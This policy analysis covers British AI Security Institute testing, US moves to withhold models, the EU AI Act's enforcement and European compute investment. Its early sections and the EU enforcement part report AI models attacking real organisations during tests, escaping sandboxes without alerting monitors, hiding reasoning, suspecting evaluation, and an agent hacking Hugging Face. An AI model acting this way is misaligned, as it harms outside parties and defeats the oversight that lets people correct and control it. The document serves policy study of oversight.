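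The testers had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. They had switched off its cyber safeguards and given it internet access, which was AISI's normal practice at the time. In those nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. It tried to manipulate a software developer, and AISI later described part of its behaviour as a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target relies on.

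AISI published an account of the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident revealed something important about Mythos 5, but it harmed people who had not agreed to take part. Because of the pause, AISI could not have run its full set of cyber tests in September, even with complete access to every new model.

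AISI next studied this behaviour with Petri, a tool in which AI models simulate the whole computer environment, so no action reaches a real system. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Such a test works only if the model behaves in the simulation as it would outside it.

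### Models that suspect a test

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions, its written reasoning, or both. On 2 December AISI published a study of how well this works, which it summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), calls a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

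Reading a model's reasoning is of little use if the model can do the hard part without writing anything down. The researchers tested this by measuring which mathematics problems models could solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These results show what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide anything in ordinary use.

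In another experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

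For a testing body, the most important finding is that Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. But just as a restaurant inspector learns less from a visit the kitchen expects, AISI learns less from testing a model that nearly always considers whether it is being tested.

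The developers' own results show the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

These results make AISI more dependent on the developers. To find out whether a model is behaving well only because it detects signs of a test, researchers need its full reasoning and versions without safeguards, which ordinary customers generally don't get.

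### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September Anthropic published the safety report for its next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they were one model with different safeguards, like the previous pair, and only vetted users received Mythos 5.1, the more permissive version. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add international partners.

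AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. METR, an American organisation, did test the model externally. British researchers could still study the underlying model through Fable 5.1, which was on general release, but they lost the chance to examine it before launch and to see what it would do with fewer safeguards.

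Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates White House cybersecurity policy, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. Neither company would comment.

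A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American models were secure before developers shared them with partners. The official said the request came "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. If so, developers had not always followed it. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June and also tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

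The case for the US government testing first has some force because, as in June, defenders need time to patch their systems, and the government has many computers to patch. This is a good reason to make foreign customers wait, but a weaker one for excluding a few dozen government testers in a close ally, particularly when some American organisations already had Mythos 5.1. Testing in sequence also takes time, and if the American review lasts until the launch, the British review will come too late to influence it.

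AISI's public response was restrained. Stan reported that its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. On 28 September the institute published its results for OpenAI's Astra, so OpenAI had evidently allowed the testing, either before the request or despite it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). As a result of the change, the December study included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

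### Whether skill gives leverage

The reversal suggests that skill at testing helps. Narayan could offer Washington a body that had found serious weaknesses in American models and worked with CAISI on a Chinese one. Losing that body would have left American companies with fewer skilled testers.

But nobody has published what Narayan said or promised, and American policy was already changing. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. A Reuters report in the Straits Times described this as a possible shift in the president's opposition to binding safety requirements. If the White House was growing more worried about safety, it might have restored access anyway. Skill had not won Britain the exemption it asked for in June, and it did not prevent the September request.

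AISI probably has more influence with the companies than with the US government. A developer benefits directly when AISI finds a flaw that the developer's staff missed, while the US government has its own testers at CAISI. The US government can also ask a developer to wait before giving AISI access. British access therefore depends on the consent of both, and either can withdraw it without breaking the law.

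Voluntary access also creates a risk to independence, since a tester that needs the next model may be tempted to go easy on the current one. AISI's published work is reassuring. It disclosed the July incident, which embarrassed both Anthropic and itself, and it published the unflattering Astra results in the middle of the dispute. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 does not appear to have been retaliation for AISI's incident report, though it came within a month of it. Press accounts attribute the decision to the White House, and in October Anthropic published its own analysis of what Mythos 5 had done.

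### What a legal right to test could do

Parliament could require developers to let AISI test a frontier model before selling it in Britain, and could fine them or block sales if they refused. Such a law would have some force against American companies, most of all Google DeepMind, because they have British customers and staff.

The law would be most useful against an informal request like the one in September, which a developer could comply with without breaking any British rule. A legal duty in Britain would have given the developer a reason to refuse, and the White House might then have had to issue a formal order. A formal order needs a legal basis, and a company can challenge it in court.

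A right to test models sold in Britain would still not have covered Mythos 5.1, the model that started the dispute, because it went only to American organisations at first. Parliament could base the right on something else, such as the company's presence in Britain, but it would then be regulating a product that a foreign company had not offered there.

The harder problem is that the two countries' laws could conflict directly. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, requiring a licence for every foreign person, the requirement would cover British testers. A developer that obeyed the British law could then face criminal penalties in the United States. It would almost certainly obey the American government and stop selling the model in Britain, so a law meant to make AI safer would have led to Britain losing access to the model.

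Compulsion might also produce worse tests. AISI's most informative studies relied on versions without safeguards, and the July investigation benefited from the developer's own analysis. A company that cooperated only because it had to could hand over the ordinary product on the last permitted day. Parliament could specify the terms, but testing methods change faster than statutes. A legal right would therefore work best as a backstop to voluntary cooperation, and it would help much less against a determined US government than against a reluctant company.

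Narayan's plans in October were more modest. According to Butcher, he intended to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give companies running critical infrastructure stricter rules for reporting AI-related security breaches. Parliament can enforce such rules because these companies operate in Britain, but the rules would not give AISI any new right to see a model.

### What Britain's domestic spending buys

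Testing does not help a hospital whose AI supplier has switched off its service. Britain has separate programmes for that problem, and they cost much more. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan, of which £750 million is for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities. The full £1.1 billion would fund AISI for more than 16 years at its 2025 budget.

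The government has also set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies. It already pays for public computers for researchers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. It planned a national open-weight model for late 2026.

This money is too little to keep a British developer at the frontier. If training costs keep multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, a budget that would pay for a frontier training run today would pay for 29% to 50% of one a year from now. Britain would have to increase its spending at the same rate to keep up.

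Spending on public supercomputers lets Britain train smaller models and run open-weight ones without relying on an American cloud company, though the machines still use American-designed chips. If Britain lost access to American models, a national open-weight model could still summarise case notes or translate letters, even if it could not replace a frontier model at finding software flaws. Investment in British companies may also keep skilled people in the country, and some of them might later work at AISI.

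The House of Commons science and technology committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies and asked for a strategy. In July, Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, drew a similar lesson from the US restrictions and called for better funding of start-ups and more British technology, from hardware to software. Before the June order, a Cambridge policy brief, ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), had already called British policy fragmented and recommended combining research, industrial policy and government purchasing in one strategy. Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, reports that the trade body UKAI repeated the criticism in October 2026, though UKAI's members would presumably gain from a larger programme.

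Better coordination would help, but the main limit would remain, which is dependence on another country for the most capable models. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted by SC Media UK, says a business can have this dependence even if it controls its data, hosting and everyday models. He calls this "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". The British plan could plausibly deliver operational sovereignty, but even that depends on where the models run. Three American companies had almost two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, and a British model on an American cloud is still subject to US orders.

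### How much control is achievable

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, considered these limits in *Locked in*, published on 11 November 2026. In the paper, Roa Powell, Nayana Prakash and Carsten Jung start from the June restrictions and the September request. They think it realistic that Britain could lose critical systems, see the economic gains from AI go abroad and be unable to regulate a dangerous technology on its own terms.

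They describe a British debate between two camps. One accepts that Britain cannot compete and wants to negotiate the best available terms of access. The other wants interdependence, in which Britain spreads its reliance beyond the United States and builds technology that other countries need. IPPR leans towards interdependence but considers Britain unlikely to control a chokepoint alone, even with ambitious reform. It proposes that Britain manage its dependence on American frontier models together with other middle powers that have substantial capabilities to pool, so that the group becomes indispensable.

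AISI's experience supports the first half of this argument. Testing is probably Britain's strongest area of AI governance, yet the White House could interrupt it with a request to two companies. A testing body is also a poor chokepoint, because a developer can release a model without it.

The second half is harder to assess. Pooling works only if the members contribute something Washington or the companies would miss, and if they stay together when one of them gets a better private offer. Britain regained its access in October, reportedly because its own minister lobbied for it. A country with a good bilateral relationship may not want to risk it for partners with less to lose.

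Testing would be a fairly easy place for allied governments to start bargaining together, since AISI already has partners. It signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany on 30 June, the day the US order ended. It also belongs to an international network of evaluators that met in Seoul in July. So far these partners mostly exchange methods and findings. To bargain together, several governments could, for example, refuse to buy a model for public services until one of their institutes had tested it, which would be harder for a developer to ignore than a refusal by one government.

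## The EU AI Act applied to models built abroad

The EU AI Act lets officials demand access to models on sale in Europe and fine companies that refuse, whereas Britain's testers need a developer's permission to examine a model. The EU has no frontier developer of its own, so the Act sets conditions for selling in the European market. Any company offering a general-purpose model to the EU's 450 million people must meet the same conditions, whether it builds the model in Paris or San Francisco. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities.

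The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a model off the European market, which gives the EU some influence over safety. But it cannot make a company keep selling a model there or stop the US government from blocking the sale.

### Which models the rules cover

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it, though the Act exempts many open-weight developers from these two duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk".

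Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use the model or because the model could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. For example, if a model readily helps users break into computer networks, every coding assistant that runs on it may do so too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the systemic risks.

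Because officials cannot easily measure such risks in advance, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in the stricter category. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

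The threshold is a tenth of the one in the abandoned US AI Diffusion rule, so it covers many models that the American rule would have missed. But like the American threshold, it stays fixed while training becomes more efficient. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that took 10^25 operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 1.5 × 10^23 by December 2026. The Commission's power to designate models individually will therefore matter more each year.

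### What developers must do

Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using it. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

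The Act makes developers responsible for testing their models. The AI Office does not approve models before they go on sale, so the Act is closer to inspection than to the licensing that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create in the United States.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework for deciding which risks are acceptable and gives the AI Office a report on each new model around the time it goes on sale. It must also make a first report of a serious incident within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

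Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signatories to the Code send their full model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this would help assess or reduce systemic risks. The public mostly sees the system cards that developers release with new models, such as the one Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These contain many test results, but outsiders cannot compare them with the confidential reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks and system cards before the Code existed, so these documents are weak evidence that the Code has changed what companies disclose.

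In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others backed an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Powers, fines and delays

The AI Office can demand information and documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code as well as the ordinary interface. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues"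 with developers as the office's first choice, with the formal powers in reserve.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also impose fines for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

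These powers took effect on schedule, although the EU delayed other parts of the Act. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes partly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk uses.

| Part of the Act | Status in December 2026 |
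|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on sale |
| Powers to investigate and fine those providers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | New, in force since 2 December 2026 |
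| Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The amendments left the systemic-risk duties unchanged and widened the AI Office's role. The Office now has sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including when a sister company makes the product. But the amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, so a company that does not sign the Code has less reason to fear that the Code will become the standard for everyone.

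### The first requests to American developers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

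By October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

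In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk says it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, the trend that AISI documented a few weeks later.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU had therefore used only its mildest formal power on American developers. Between the summer incidents and that statement, both companies launched several new models.

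The Commission can also act under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so OpenAI must assess the risks of that service, for example to elections and minors. But this law does not regulate how a company builds or trains a model, as the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald points out in an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

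### What the AI Office has tested

There is no public sign that the AI Office has tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's work. This access could help the EU find weaknesses in its own systems, but it does not give the AI Office evidence of whether a developer is complying with the Act.

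The office would struggle to test every new model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, far fewer than AISI had a year earlier. The July amendments call for adequate staff and funding but leave the amounts to the normal budget process. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Outside experts could make up for some of the staff shortage, but many of the most experienced work for developers or AISI.

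Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's own party, has also criticized the Commission. He said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes.

### Models kept off the European market

The Act's duties apply only if a developer places a model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Freshfields summarises, offering a model through an API, a cloud service, an app or a chatbot counts as placing it on the market, even if it is free. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act's scope to exclude European use in their contracts.

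Mythos 5.1 shows how this could limit the EU. Only American organisations could use it at first, so on a simple reading Anthropic did not have to provide Europe with an evaluation of it. But the AI Office could argue that the underlying model was already on the European market as Fable 5.1, and demand access to the less restricted version. The Code supports this argument because it already provides for giving some outside evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards, though no court has considered the argument. Another US order like June's would also create the same conflict of laws that a British right to test would face.

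The Act is harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can punish either company for what happened during testing.

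There are some grounds for a broader reading. Weil lists two exceptions to the rule that internal models are outside the Act. The first applies when the model is essential to a product or service, and the second when its use affects people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for its commercial successor might meet the first condition, and an agent that breaks into a server full of personal data might meet the second. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo for the testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to bring internal models within the Act and gives particular attention to the research exemption as an obstacle.

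The Commission may be able to avoid the question. Both companies already sell other models in Europe, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks from developing those models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be strongest if the model that escaped was an early version of one later sold in Europe, and weaker if the model is never released.

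### Whether EU rules change models elsewhere

European rules have sometimes become global ones, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". The standard example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. To comply with it, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere.

Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of whether the AI Act will work the same way. Iradukunda (2025) argues that it will for companies that sign the Code, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. Christoph (2026) replies that AI compliance is easier to divide by market, since a company can sell an identical model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for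 frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model, but only if the EU specifies them early enough to affect training.

Which view is right depends on the duty. A company cannot protect a model's weights from theft for Europeans alone, because the same weights serve customers everywhere. The same is true of secure testing environments, so if the Commission's questions lead OpenAI to build a stronger sandbox, people in Brazil and Canada will be safer too. Evaluations also produce knowledge that applies everywhere, though a company could choose to act on the results only in Europe.

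Documentation and incident reports are easy to limit to Europe, as Christoph argues. Iradukunda underestimates how easily some safeguards can be limited too. A developer could vary classifiers by country, much as Anthropic varied them between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and this would cost little compared with training a second model.

A developer can also launch later in Europe or not at all. The lost sales cost it more than extra paperwork would, but this option can be attractive when a model is new and computing power is scarce. The EU therefore has the most influence over products that companies want to sell widely and the least over restricted ones such as Mythos, which may be the most dangerous.

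The mapping by Schwab and colleagues showed that other middle powers have not copied the Act's duty to evaluate models. California regulates frontier developers, but its law has a threshold of 10^26 operations and its harm categories have no direct European counterpart. Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of the two laws' incident rules (Gomez et al., 2026), which identified the lack of any duty to report near misses as a gap. A developer that caught an escaping agent just before it reached another company's servers might therefore not have to report it.

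### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Anton Leicht, who advises middle powers to concentrate on how people use AI at home, thinks the European approach is a mistake. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that using middle powers' domestic laws to constrain frontier development always had marginal value and is now counterproductive. The EU could once regulate foreign technology companies because few people in Washington paid attention, but AI is now too prominent for that. He also argues that the Act has faltered through repeated delays and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption while capturing few of its gains.

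The EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses but kept the frontier rules on schedule, so the point about delays is weaker than it looks. The point about fragile enforcement is stronger. Uuk summarises a New York Times article which found that competitiveness fears had slowed the Act's implementation and that a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

Schwab and colleagues give a reason to regulate models as well as their uses. A developer largely determines a model's dangerous capabilities during training, and every product built on the model inherits them. A country that regulates only use has to find each harmful product separately, often after it has hurt someone. That may be good enough for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that can attack a power grid, especially if the attacker is abroad and ignores local law.

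To show that regulation is counterproductive, and not just ineffective, Leicht would need evidence that it makes Europe less safe or causes it to lose access. Developers could leave Europe because of the Act, or the US government could retaliate, which is the more serious risk. The Act does not appear to have caused the cut-offs of 2026. The US government ordered the June cut-off, which also affected countries with no comparable law, and Anthropic was working with that government when it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

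### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed European digital rules since 2025. That April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. In August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's platform rules, from entering the United States.

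More recently, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, publicly dismissed Europe's hopes for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, notes that Helberg did not discuss why Europe wants it. Reiners also recounts that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign a supply-chain declaration after the June cut-off, he mainly sought a guarantee of access to American chips and models, but returned without one. The EU's power to regulate American companies had not given it enough leverage to secure guaranteed access to their products.

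The effect of American pressure on enforcement is hard to measure. There is no public evidence that the Commission dropped a case against an AI developer because of an American threat. In January 2026, after the tariff threat and the travel ban, it opened an investigation of X over sexual images made with the company's Grok tool. The October requests and the planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that the threats have not stopped enforcement. But pressure can also influence the Commission before it opens a case. According to the New York Times, Commission leaders had not decided by late September whether to strengthen AI regulation, partly because of the possible geopolitical consequences.

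European users' dependence on foreign models may restrain the Commission more than tariffs do. Its strongest sanction is to order a model off the market, but European hospitals, banks and software companies would then lose a service they rely on, as they did in June. OpenAI and Anthropic know this, so the Commission's threat to ban their best models is hard to believe while Europe has no comparable replacement. A fine is easier to impose because it leaves the service running. Better European models would help users and make the AI Office's threat of a ban more credible, even if they stayed some way behind the frontier.

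## Europe's spending on its own models and computing power

European governments wanted their own AI models long before June 2026, and the US order gave them a new argument. The order came days before the G7 summit in Evian and VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European control of AI as the obsession of both events. While Claude Fable 5 was still offline, President Emmanuel Macron warned at VivaTech that Europeans would become "consumers of a technology made by others". He asked them to support open-source software and choose European suppliers (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*).

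Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown, because the White House has less self-destructive ways to put pressure on its allies. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital would lose its service in a cutoff whether or not Washington meant to coerce its government.

### Old plans and new decisions

Much of what Europe announced after the order was already in preparation. In November 2025, Macron had urged public bodies to prefer European technology, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. In February 2025, the European Commission first revealed its plan for very large data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. An informal call then drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. A week after the order, the Commission chose a consortium to build a European frontier model, through a contest it had opened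 in February.

The French government reacted fastest. *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI* (Jucan, 2026) reports that on 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France would end a contract with the American data company Palantir and invest another €655 million in AI. Officials are unlikely to have assembled that sum in four days, so the order probably influenced the timing more than the amount. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called the investment derisory compared with the hundreds of billions going into American AI.

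The clearest new step came on 2 December, when Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a technology summit in Paris. Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) reports the launch of EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI. In a joint statement in September, France and the Netherlands had promised investment commitments and "bankable projects" (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that Macron was still asking for more public and private money.

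### The gigafactories

Through its InvestAI programme, the EU hopes to raise €30 billion for up to seven AI gigafactories, with about €10 billion coming from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sites would together more than double the EU's AI computing power.

The tender opened on 30 July and covers two sizes of site. The funding terms below come from the Commission's announcement, reprinted by CDE Almería, and the chip numbers come from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

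| | Smaller sites (up to four) | Larger sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips per site when complete | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven sites go ahead, the EU would contribute €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and the participating states must at least match it. Only the first €1 billion is firm, because the rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028. In the first phase, a smaller site needs only about 25,000 chips, as many as Europe's most powerful existing AI factory has, so the firm money supports roughly a third of the chips planned for those sites.

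Governments promise to buy computing time once an AI gigafactory is running, but companies have to finance the site until then, including its construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion.

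Operators therefore need other large customers, and the tender lets them sign up global cloud companies. Services that those companies run from a gigafactory may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. An American cloud company could therefore become a gigafactory's most important customer, even though the programme is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on such companies. However, the tender requires operators to plan how they will broaden their customer base over time.

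Several groups have prepared bids. A French consortium called AION, which includes Iliad, Orange and the power company EDF, wants to start with 100 megawatts and eventually reach one gigawatt, according to Maddyness (2026). The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* describes a 200-megawatt proposal. Nokia, Telia and three other companies plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Spain and Portugal propose a €4 billion site at Móra la Nova, according to the researcher Lockwood's notes.

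On 5 November the EU body running the tender postponed the deadline for the smaller sites so that national governments could finish approving their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The Commission expects to sign contracts in 2027 and allows 18 months after signing for sites to start operating, so some may not open until 2029.

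### American chips and European electricity

The gigafactories will depend mainly on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but these do not prevent the US Commerce Department from blocking sales. Chips already installed would keep working if it did, but Europe would need a good model to run on them.

Europe's higher electricity prices add relatively little to the cost of a large computing site. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies pay two to three times American prices for electricity. A 200-megawatt site running all year uses about 1.75 terawatt-hours. If power costs €50 more per megawatt-hour than in the United States, the site pays an extra €88 million a year, about 1% of the reported cost of the AION project. Getting a large enough grid connection may matter more than the price.

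### Mistral's position

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). South Korea's Samsung led the round, and the Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads.

Mistral is also building its own data centres. It borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a data centre near Paris, according to Linklaters, which advised the banks. The company wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *French start-up Mistral raises $830m for data centre in Paris* (2026). It plans a 1.4-gigawatt campus with the French public investment bank, the Emirati investor MGX and Nvidia. Mistral is Europe's main alternative to American AI, but it relies on American chips and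 on Korean and Emirati money.

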